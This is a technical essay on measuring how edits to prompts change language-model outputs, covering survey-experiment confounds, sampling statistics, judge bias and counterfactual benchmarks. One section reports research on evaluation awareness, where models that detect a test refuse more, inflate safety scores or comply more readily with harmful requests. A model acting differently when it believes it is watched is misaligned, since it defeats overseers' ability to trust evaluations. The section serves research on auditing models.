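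### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer to reveal the experimental design to the model, which they call unblinding. In their revised instructions, they tell the model that the price is random, what its range is, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%.

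They also trained GPT-4o mini on their human survey data, with and without a description of the design, and tested it on kinds of product it hadn't seen in training. In some runs they mixed in Amazon purchase records, which contain no examples of people deciding not to buy. The table gives the average error in the predicted purchase rates.

| Extra training | Design hidden in the test | Design revealed in the test |
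|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, design hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, design revealed | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, design hidden | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, design revealed | 0.145 | 0.120 |

The untrained model did worse than always guessing 50%, which can never be off by more than 0.5. Training on human answers helped far more than revealing the design. Revealing the design affected the trained models most when the irrelevant Amazon data was included.

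However, this comparison changes more than one concept at once. The original instructions tell the model that it is a customer, while the revised ones call it an expert in predicting customer behaviour. Some of the gain may come from the new role, or from the price range, which hints at the product's normal price. A model can also reduce the error, which measures how close the purchase rates are, without getting the effect of price right. A more direct test would repeat the fill-in-the-blank questions with the revised instructions and see whether the rival's price still rises.

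Unblinding also changes the situation under study. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research with language models, warns that an explicit experimental framing can alter the thought processes the researcher wants to simulate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which covers simulations of groups, recommends that simulated participants not know about the experiment. By its count, only 30% of simulations of how opinions and information spread met this standard.

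Whether to tell the model that the edited detail is random depends on the purpose. A forecaster who wants accurate purchase rates loses little by telling the model that the price is random, but an auditor who says the names on the CVs are random reveals that this is a discrimination test, and the results may not reflect what the model does with ordinary CVs.

### The same problem in surveys of people

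Human readers also fill in what a text leaves out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a name to the condition that rules this out. Let $Z$ be the version of the text that person $i$ reads, and $B_i$ that person's beliefs about everything the experimenter wants to hold fixed. The versions are information equivalent if

$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every } i$$

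They tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it wasn't. Respondents then answered questions about ten other features of the country, such as its wealth, religion and trade with the United States, as they were ten years earlier. The two groups' beliefs differed on all ten. People who read about a democracy were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and an American ally.

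Dafoe and colleagues predicted this pattern by assuming that readers infer whatever usually accompanies the stated fact, much as GPT-4o mini seems to have done with prices. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on religion or wealth. Stating a fact can even make the problem worse. If the text places the country in the Middle East, readers may infer more about its religion from whether it is a democracy, because the two are more closely linked there than in the world as a whole.

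The most effective remedy was to add a random event to the story. In this version, an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president survives and the country stays a democracy, or he dies and the army takes over. Readers have little reason to think that the country's religion affects whether the shot kills him. For Coca-Cola, the equivalent might be a labelling error that changes one price in one shop, though a shopper might then wonder what they will be charged at the till.

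This approach narrows the question to fragile democracies, and readers might also feel sympathy for a president who survives. Dafoe and colleagues checked for sympathy by reversing the story, so that killing a dictator brings democracy, and got a similar result. The random event also has to be convincing. In a study of workplace childcare, a lottery for places left some differences in belief, perhaps because the text didn't give the odds and people who lost assumed there were few places.

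A finding can still hold when information equivalence fails. Americans were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the nuclear scenario, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the shooting version.

### What a first name signals

Many hiring experiments use a first name to signal race or gender, but a name signals other things too. Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study in which participants decide on support for a welfare applicant called, for example, Emily or Latoya. The name also changed participants' beliefs about such things as the applicant's work history. A second version added a rating of the applicant as a worker. This reduced most of these differences, but the name still affected participants' guesses about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. Dafoe and colleagues therefore caution against treating the remaining gap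 in support as definitive evidence of racial hostility.

Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. Replacing "Daniel" with "Dorothy" on a CV would probably raise the applicant's apparent age by decades, while "Emily" would keep it about the same. Using many names for each group averages out the quirks of any one name, but not the associations the names share. If most of the Black names in an experiment suggest a poorer background, adding more names of the same kind won't separate race from class.

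Experimenters can instead choose names that readers rate as similar in class and age. The result then applies to people with such names, who may not be typical of their group. Writing "Gender: female" avoids the problem, but looks odd on a CV in countries where applicants don't normally state their gender.

### When the inference belongs in the effect

Whether to remove an inference depends on what would happen if the concept changed in the real world. A shop may raise the price of Coca-Cola without changing the price of the drink beside it, and a simulation that changes both would then give the wrong answer. But real shoppers may take a higher price as a sign of better quality. A good simulation should keep that inference, because it is one of the ways prices affect demand.

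Whether to count what a model infers from a name depends on the purpose of the test. If a model rejects Latoya for a job because her name suggests a poor background, she has still lost the job because of her name, and a regulator looking for unequal treatment should count that. A developer trying to fix the model also needs to know whether it responds to race itself or to class. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) raises a similar possibility for elections, where a candidate's race might affect votes only through what voters infer about the candidate's party.

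One way to separate the two is to run the experiment with and without stating the inferred fact. Suppose changing the name lowers a CV's score by 8 points, but only by 3 when both versions describe the same middle-class childhood. Inferred class then seems to account for 5 of the 8 points. This assumes that the added sentence changes only the model's beliefs about class and doesn't make class more important to the score, as the rival's price became for Coca-Cola.

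A total effect doesn't capture everything a model may infer from an edit either, because it includes only what the concept would cause. Readers also infer causes from their results. From a career break on a CV without a name, a model may infer that the applicant is a woman, even though taking a break doesn't change anyone's gender.

### Edits that make a prompt look like a test

A model may also infer that the prompt is a test and that nobody needs the answer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists signs of a test identified by earlier researchers, such as evaluation vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer and unusual formality. A concept edit can easily add such a sign, for example by stating an applicant's race where a real CV wouldn't.

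The resulting bias could raise or lower refusal rates. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that wrote they were being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may comply more readily with a harmful request because real harm seems unlikely.

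Small changes to a prompt can affect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave during a task. Most of the models rarely mentioned a test, so the paper measured awareness from their activations. Awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) eliminated this awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found fewer signs of unspoken awareness in Claude after rewriting prompts to be more realistic.

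Format complicates these measurements. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to tell standard test questions from ordinary chat messages. The probe mostly learned to recognise format. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat messages as structured test items, such as multiple-choice questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting chat messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect. After retraining on examples where format and purpose varied separately, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages.

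The experiment didn't measure whether the model's answers changed, but its result is a reason for caution when converting open questions to multiple choice for easier scoring. It also raises a doubt about *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, which rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to look more like real use and judged their realism with a linear probe.

Testing for this effect also requires an edit that changes only one thing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they begin "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compares broader styles. Its test-like prompts have headings like those in a marking scheme and ask the model to show its work, while its everyday prompts ask only for the answer. A longer reply to the test-like prompts could therefore be due to the request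 to show work rather than the model inferring that it is being tested.

In an audit, it helps to make both versions equally conspicuous. Comparing "Race: Black" with "Race: white" is safer than comparing either one with a CV that doesn't mention race, because both versions suggest a test to the same degree. But if that hint leads the model to treat the two applicants equally, the audit will find no effect and miss a bias that appears with ordinary CVs. A first name is less conspicuous, but it also carries associations with class and age.

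## Measuring the response

A language model normally picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and comparing one answer from the base prompt with one from the edited prompt shows little about the edit's effect. Researchers collect many answers to each version, compare how often each answer occurs, and estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

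### The nurse example

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. In 100 trials, GPT-3.5 chose B 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose B, now a man, 30% of the time.

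The difference is 44 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{100} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100}} \approx 0.063$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 32 to 56 points. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparing only one answer per version would have been nearly useless. An answer to the original question and an answer to the edited one would differ about 60% of the time, but two answers to the original question would also differ 38% of the time.

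The interval covers only the randomness in GPT-3.5's answers to these two questions. Thousands more answers to them would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model treats other nurses or other jobs. Matton and colleagues discarded every reply that chose neither candidate and sampled again until they had 100 choices, so these percentages wouldn't show whether the swap made GPT-3.5 refuse more often. Counting "no choice" as a third answer would make any such change visible.

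### Averaging over many prompts

For an average effect $\bar d$ over $n$ prompts, the standard error depends on how much the individual differences in score, $d_i$, vary:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

Testing one model on two versions of each prompt is a paired comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for comparing two models on the same questions, and the formula works equally well here. Some prompts are harder than others, and subtracting one score from the other within each pair keeps that variation from counting as noise.

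In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers a test of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that after pairing, randomness in the answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions. The same is probably true of concept edits, since one model's answers to two nearly identical prompts should have a lot in common.

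Treating every answer as a separate observation overstates the precision. Fifty answers to each of 30 questions still cover only 30 questions. The simplest solution is to average the answers to each prompt first. Edits that start from the same base prompt should also be grouped. The roughly 2,500 word-count edits that Kalibhat and colleagues collected, for example, come from only 100 questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. In one reading test, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

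Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, as a shortcut, because this changes the behaviour under study. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5 might always choose B in the original nurse question and always choose A after the swap, which would turn a 44-point effect into a 100-point one. An edit that lowers the chance of an answer from 95% to 85% might appear to have no effect.

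A better way to remove the randomness is to read the model's probabilities directly. If the model answers with a single letter and its developer makes the probabilities available, one query per prompt is enough. This doesn't work when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, as GPT-3.5 did in the nurse example, because the final letter then depends on that reasoning, which can vary from run to run.

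### Kullback–Leibler divergence

A difference in percentages is enough when there are two possible answers. When there are four, an edit might move some answers from A to C and others from B to D, and it helps to have one number for the whole change. Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P(y)$ is the share of answer $y$ before the edit and $Q(y)$ its share afterwards, the divergence of the edited distribution from the original is

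$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y) \ln \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

The ratio $Q(y)/P(y)$ is how many times more common an answer became. The formula takes the logarithm of each ratio and averages the logarithms, weighting each answer by how common it is after the edit. The result is zero if nothing changed and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, because it uses the natural logarithm. In the nurse example,

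$$0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} + 0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} \approx 0.42 \text{ nats}$$

This number measures how easily someone who sees only the answers could tell which version of the question produced them. Each answer to the edited question multiplies the odds in favour of that version by about 1.5 ($e^{0.42}$) on average, so a handful of answers would usually be enough.

The divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the swap had raised B's share from 26% to 70%, the result would still be 0.42. An auditor who wants to know whether a model favours women therefore also needs the signed difference.

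Divergence also gives more weight to changes in rare answers. An increase from 50% to 60% produces a divergence of 0.02 nats, while an increase from 1% to 11% produces 0.17. If an answer appears after the edit but never appeared before it, the divergence is infinite, so the analyst has to assign that answer a small starting probability.

### The noise floor

Chance differences between two samples can be positive or negative, so they tend to cancel in an average. Divergence can't be negative, so chance always pushes it up. With $k$ possible answers and $n$ samples per version, two samples from the same prompt differ on average by about

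$$\frac{k-1}{n}$$

This approximation holds when no answer is very rare. With four answers and 50 samples, it gives $(4-1)/50 = 0.06$ nats, even though nothing has changed. For the nurse example, it gives 0.01, far below the measured 0.42.

Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers per question in their main experiments, and many of the effects they report are only 0.02 to 0.04. They estimated these effects with a statistical model that reduces noise, so the 0.06 doesn't apply directly. But the statistical model also seems to produce small estimates where there is no detectable effect. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always answered "undetermined", whether the men's wealth was stated, swapped or removed. The estimated effect of wealth was still 0.03, the same as for the other two concepts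 in the question, so 0.03 is best read here as no detectable effect.

The simplest way to find the noise floor is to send the base prompt twice, treat the second copy as an edit, and run the whole analysis on the results. It also helps to include an edit that ought to have a large effect. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in medical cases and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller of their two models and 96% for the larger, so their method could at least detect an obvious effect.

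### Small effects that rarely change an answer

The flip rate, the share of prompts whose answer changes, misses any shift too small to change the answer. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on probabilities were far better at detecting moderate effects.

An experiment with biographies shows how far the measures can diverge. Qwen3 32B had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor", $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by about 0.5. Chance can't plausibly explain this drop, yet the gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

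When the model is undecided about a biography, a drop of 0.5 in the log-odds lowers the chance of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the log-odds were typically at least 15 units from zero, so the model was almost certain of its answer and a drop of 0.5 made no practical difference. The bias would therefore matter mainly for people whose biographies leave their job unclear.

### Pooling related concepts

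Fifty answers give a noisy estimate of any single edit's effect, and collecting thousands for each edit would be expensive. Matton and colleagues instead use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects in a dataset together, so the estimate for one concept also uses data from related concepts.

For each question $x$, the model picks one answer as a baseline and describes the log-odds of every other answer $y$ against it:

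$$\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(\text{baseline})} = \alpha_{y,x} + \beta_{y,e}\, I_e$$

Here $\alpha_{y,x}$ is the starting point for the original question, $I_e$ is 1 if edit $e$ has been made and 0 if not, and $\beta_{y,e}$ is the effect of the edit. The model assumes that all effects in one category $K$, such as identity, come from a bell curve centred on zero:

$$\beta_{y,e} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_K)$$

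The spread $\sigma_K$ is learned from the data. Centring the curve on zero means we expect concepts in a category to have effects of similar size but not necessarily in the same direction. This suits gender, which might favour candidate A in one question and candidate B in another.

In practice, the model pulls noisy estimates towards zero. If $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from one edit's own data and $s$ is its standard error, the pooled estimate is roughly

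$$\frac{\sigma_K^2}{\sigma_K^2 + s^2}\,\hat\beta$$

In the nurse example, the swap changed the log-odds of choosing B by −1.9, with a standard error of 0.32. If the question belonged to a dataset where identity usually has large effects, with $\sigma_K = 1.5$, the pooled estimate would be −1.8. If identity rarely mattered in the other questions and $\sigma_K$ were 0.3, the estimate would shrink to −0.9.

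That shrinkage is sensible if a lone large effect is probably a fluke, but it misleads when one concept really differs from the rest of its category. If race strongly affects a model's answers but names and hobbies don't, putting all three in one "identity" category will make the effect of race look smaller than it is. It can also make names and hobbies look more influential, because the large effect of race raises $\sigma_K$ and so weakens the shrinkage towards zero. Broad categories, like the three in Matton and colleagues' social-bias experiment, make such mixtures more likely.

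Analysts can check for this by comparing the pooled estimates with estimates from each edit's data alone. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests a similar check for error estimates, because a single shared variance is an approximation when groups of questions behave differently. If pooling sharply shrinks all the largest effects in a category, analysts may want to collect more answers for those edits.

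### Testing for a change in free text

Many prompts ask for an essay or some advice, with no fixed list of answers to count. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test for such cases:

1. Collect the same number of responses to the base prompt and the edited prompt.
2. Turn each response into an embedding and measure the similarity between pairs of responses.
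3. Compare the similarities among the base prompt's responses with the similarities between the two prompts' responses. The gap between these two sets of numbers is the effect size, $\omega$.
4. Shuffle the labels that show which prompt each response came from, recalculate $\omega$, and repeat many times.

The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an $\omega$ at least as large as the real one. If the edit has no effect, the labels are arbitrary and the real $\omega$ should be typical of the shuffled values. Shuffling requires no further calls to the target model.

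Rauba and colleagues applied the test to a healthcare question, with instructions such as "Act as a doctor" placed before it. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a paper reviewer for an AI conference) did. Perhaps surprisingly, "child" and "robot from the future" didn't. The medical roles still had $\omega$ values of 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.32 for the comedian, so $\omega$ has a noise floor too.

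A non-significant result means only that the test detected no change in the similarity scores. If two letters of advice differ only in the dose of a drug, their embeddings may be almost identical. The test was also less sensitive to changes in longer prompts.

A sample can also be much larger than needed. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked about "R.A. Fisher". The share of "yes" answers rose from 87.0% to 94.8%. The full stops may not be the only change, because the caption to their results gives the second question as "Was he a great man?" They collected 168,700 answers to each version, but about 210 would have been enough to detect a gap of this size 80% of the time.

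Statistical significance therefore doesn't show that a concept matters. Acharyya and colleagues propose testing the edited prompt against a whole set of rewordings $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that the user considers equivalent. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of "yes" answers to rewording $j$ and $\hat p'$ the share for the edited prompt, the test reports a change only if

$$\min_j |\hat p_j - \hat p'| > \varepsilon$$

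The result for the edited prompt must differ from the result for every rewording by more than a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. This test is stricter than a comparison with one control edit, but it can miss a real bias. If rewordings give rates from 80% to 95% and a change of gender always lowers the rate by five points, most edited prompts will still fall within that range.

Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, medical question and model, and found that the results depended heavily on what the edit was compared with. In 14 combinations, the edit changed the output more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14, its effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase.

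### Testing many concepts at once

With a 5% significance threshold, one test in 20 will give a false alarm when there is no effect. If none of the 314 removals in Matton and colleagues' medical experiment had any effect, about 16 would still come out as significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Yang and colleagues applied it within groups of 12 tests when they reanalysed MedPerturb, which lowered the threshold to about 0.004. At that threshold, about 0.5 false alarms would be expected by chance, so their five significant results probably reflect a real effect. All five came from adding expressive words and exclamations to prompts for the smaller model.

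The correction makes the tests miss more real effects. Rauba and colleagues give a formula for the extra samples needed to make up for this. For 314 tests, each prompt needs about 2.7 times as many answers.

Two other corrections are less strict. Holm's method tests the smallest p-value at the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes the threshold slightly for each one after it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but aims to keep their expected share among the reported effects below a chosen level, such as 5%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

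$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

and reports that effect and all those before it. Suppose five concepts have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30. Bonferroni keeps one of them, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. The last method suits a search for concepts worth a closer look, while an accusation of discrimination calls for a stricter one.

Any correction method has to count every comparison the researchers ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, automatically corrects for all of them so that users can't correct only for the results they choose to report. A related mistake is to notice a pattern in some answers and then test it on the same answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) avoids this by having a language model propose differences based on answers to one set of prompts,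 then testing them on another set with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

### When the edit affects the autorater

So far, the score has been a plain fact about the answer, such as which candidate the model chose. Kalibhat and colleagues' word counter and equation solver also apply the same rule to every answer, though they can fail on one that is oddly formatted. Images had no exact check, so Kalibhat and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each picture matched its prompt.

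The image generators produced three pictures per prompt, and each prompt received the lowest of the three scores. This makes the result sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of good pictures, with each error independent of the others, about 14% of prompts with three good pictures would count as mismatches.

Two numbers describe such a judge: its sensitivity $q_1$, the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of bad outputs it rejects. If the true pass rate is $p$, the judge reports

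$$r = q_1 p + (1-q_0)(1-p)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a sample that people have also labelled. Solving the equation for $p$ then gives a corrected pass rate:

$$p = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

If the judge is equally accurate on both versions of a prompt, its errors shrink the measured effect by the factor $q_1 + q_0 - 1$ but don't change its sign, as long as the judge does better than chance. A judge whose accuracy changes with the edit is a more serious problem because it can reverse the sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a change raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new outputs. Based on the example's figures, the judge's ordinary errors shrink the 2 points to 1.7. The lower sensitivity then removes another $0.03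 \times 65 = 1.95$ points, so the improvement appears as a decline of 0.25 points.

Concept edits can easily bias the judge, especially when it sees the prompt. If a judge reads an applicant's name along with the target model's advice, it may rate the same advice differently for Daniel and Emily. One check is to show the judge an identical reply with each version of the prompt. Any difference in score must then come from the judge. Hiding the prompt removes this source of bias, but a judge deciding whether a picture matches the prompt needs to see it. Even without the prompt, the judge may respond to features of the reply that the edit changed, such as its length or tone.

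*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues that researchers should check an LLM judge on the pair of prompts they want to compare, since high overall accuracy doesn't rule out a biased comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing models, and warns that even a modest bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found, in tests on real judge data, that correcting the scores with some human labels kept false alarms at the intended rate.

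Using several judges reduces a different source of error, the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models rate the safety of 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and adding more responses doesn't reduce that variance. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions roughly halved the standard error. The problem should be smaller for concept edits, because if a judge is equally strict with both versions, its strictness cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7% of the variance and may not cancel out.

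Checking for the kind of error that reversed the sign above takes a lot of labelling. To reliably detect a drop in a judge's sensitivity from 90% to 87%, people would need to label about 1,800 good outputs from each version of the prompt. For small effects, redesigning the task so that a program can score it may take less work.

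## How accurate edit-based estimates are

Collecting more answers makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error a faulty edit introduces. Checking an estimate requires both the text as it would have been if the concept had been different and the target model's response to that text. Nobody has that text for an ordinary prompt, so researchers have either asked people to write it or generated every text from their own causal rules. Estimates from model-written edits were more accurate than the alternatives when people wrote the reference texts, but less accurate when rules generated them.

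### Restaurant reviews edited by people

For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and had crowdworkers rewrite them to change the verdict on the food, service, ambiance or noise and keep everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the new verdict was the intended one. These labels show that the concept changed, but not that everything else stayed the same, and the judge models in Klein's study rejected most of the CEBaB pairs they were given.

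The target models predict a star rating, so an effect is a list of five changes in probability, one for each rating. Let $r$ be the effect measured with the human edit and $m$ the estimate under test. There are three ways to measure how far apart they are:

$$\|r-m\|, \qquad 1-\frac{r\cdot m}{\|r\|\,\|m\|}, \qquad \big|\,\|r\|-\|m\|\,\big|$$

Euclidean distance covers both the direction and size of the effect, cosine distance covers only direction, and norm difference covers only size. Later studies average the three into one number, the error distance. Suppose a change to a CV actually moves the probabilities of "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding" by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, and the estimates are −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The three distances are then 0.24, 0.06 and 0.23, so the error distance is 0.18.

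Abraham and colleagues tested several explanation methods, most of which work on the model's internals or fit a simpler model to its predictions. A crude baseline did at least as well as any of them. It finds another real review with the desired combination of verdicts and compares the model's predictions for the two reviews. This is a simple form of matching, which uses an existing text instead of writing a new one as a concept edit would.

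None of those methods rewrote the review. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, added rewriting and tested it on five target models, the largest being Llama 2 13B. The errors below are averages over 24 kinds of change, and each estimate uses one edited or matched text.

| Method | Error distance |
|---|---|
| Edits by T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
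| Edits by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict star ratings | 0.66 |
| A random review with the new verdict | 0.66 |

Matching uses an encoder to compute an embedding of each text, then picks the candidate whose embedding is most similar to the original's. The best matching method used an encoder trained to give each review an embedding close to those of ChatGPT's edits of it. This method's error fell to 0.09 when Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool of candidates, so matching can work very well if the pool happens to contain the right text.

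Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on political tweets, changing the writer's apparent age, gender or job. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. But the reference edits were also model-generated, as Gat and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 wrote them, and two models from one company may well edit in similar ways.

### Texts generated from known rules

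In LIBERTy, the references come from the causal rules that Toker and colleagues used to generate the texts. In the CV data, for example, education depends on codes for race ($R$), age group ($A$) and gender ($G$), plus random noise:

$$E = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(R+A+G)+\varepsilon\big)$$

The result is always between 0 (high school) and 3 (a doctorate). With zero noise, the formula gives 0.4 for a 40-year-old Black woman ($R=0$, $A=1$, $G=0$), which rounds down to high school. It gives 0.8 for a man of the same age and race ($G=1$), which rounds up to a bachelor's degree. Education then affects the rules for work experience, volunteering and certificates.

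GPT-4o turns the finished list of values into a personal statement, using a template and some invented personal details. To produce the reference, the researchers keep the noise, template and personal details, change the gender, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the whole statement again. They set its temperature to zero so that random word choice doesn't add to the difference.

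The three datasets contain about 3,200 pairs of texts in total. The first has the personal statements, which the target model rates for quality. The second has forum posts in which patients describe their symptoms, and the model picks migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The third has interviews with nurses, from which the model predicts whether they will face verbal or physical violence at work. Human raters found 94% of the specified concept values in the texts on average, but only 85% in the CVs, so even these references are imperfect.

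Besides error distance, Toker and colleagues report order-faithfulness, which measures whether an estimate ranks two changes to the same text correctly. If a master's degree raises the chance of "outstanding" more than a certificate does, the estimates should show the same order. With reference effects $r_1$ and $r_2$ and estimates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the score is the share of outcome classes for which

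$$\mathrm{sign}(r_1-r_2)=\mathrm{sign}(m_1-m_2)$$

Gat and colleagues proved that estimates from approximate counterfactual texts always rank average effects correctly, but the proof assumes that the expected prediction is the same for the approximate text as for the true counterfactual. That assumption may not hold when a language model writes the edit.

Toker and colleagues tested five target models. Three were small ones trained on the generated data (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B), while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o only received instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the edits. These are the averages over all models and datasets:

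| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written edits | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The winner resembles the method that had done no better than a random review on CEBaB.

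### Why the result reversed

Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both edit by changing as little of the text as possible, and that a method scores well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. LIBERTy instead requires the change to follow the process that produced the text, and an editor model can only guess at that process.

A model making an edit can guess inconsistently how the change should affect other concepts. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make a patient's cough milder and told it that a cough can affect a sore throat. One edit left the throat nearly as painful as before, and another made it only slightly sore. CEBaB's references measure something closer to an isolated effect, while LIBERTy's measure a total effect, which includes changes to any concepts that depend on the edited one.

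But missed knock-on changes don't seem to be the main cause, because edits score worst on the disease data, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other concept. The error there is 0.67 and the order-faithfulness is 0.36. The comparison of editing instructions described earlier doesn't support this explanation either. Toker and colleagues describe one version as keeping every other concept fixed, yet its printed wording includes a note that linked concepts "may require adjustments".

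I would put more weight on the fact that GPT-4o rewrites the entire text for each reference.

An edit can change far more than the concept it targets. In one published pair, the edit raises an applicant's socioeconomic background from low to medium, but the new statement also says that she led teams and boosted brand visibility, neither of which is in the original. If the target model then rates her higher, the reference value for the effect of her background includes the whole increase.

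A short calculation shows how this can favour matching even over a perfect edit. Write the model's score for the original as $t+q$, where $t$ is typical of texts with those concepts and $q$ comes from this text's other details. The concept change moves $t$ to $t'$. A perfect edit keeps the details, while the regenerated text has new ones, $q'$. Matching uses $k$ other texts, whose details contribute $\bar q$ on average:

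| | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reference | $t'-t+q'-q$ |
| Perfect edit | $t'-t$ |
| Matching | $t'-t+\bar q-q$ |

The edit differs from the reference by $q'-q$, and matching differs from it by $q'-\bar q$. If all the details are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is $2\sigma^2$ for the edit and $(1+1/k)\sigma^2$ for matching with $k$ texts. Toker and colleagues average three matched texts, so matching has the smaller error, $1.33\sigma^2$ against $2\sigma^2$, even though the edit gives the exact effect of the concept. If the details of the original and the reference have a correlation of $\rho$, the edit's average squared error becomes $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, which is smaller than matching's when $\rho$ exceeds one third. A person who edits a review keeps most of its details, which would explain why edits do well on CEBaB.

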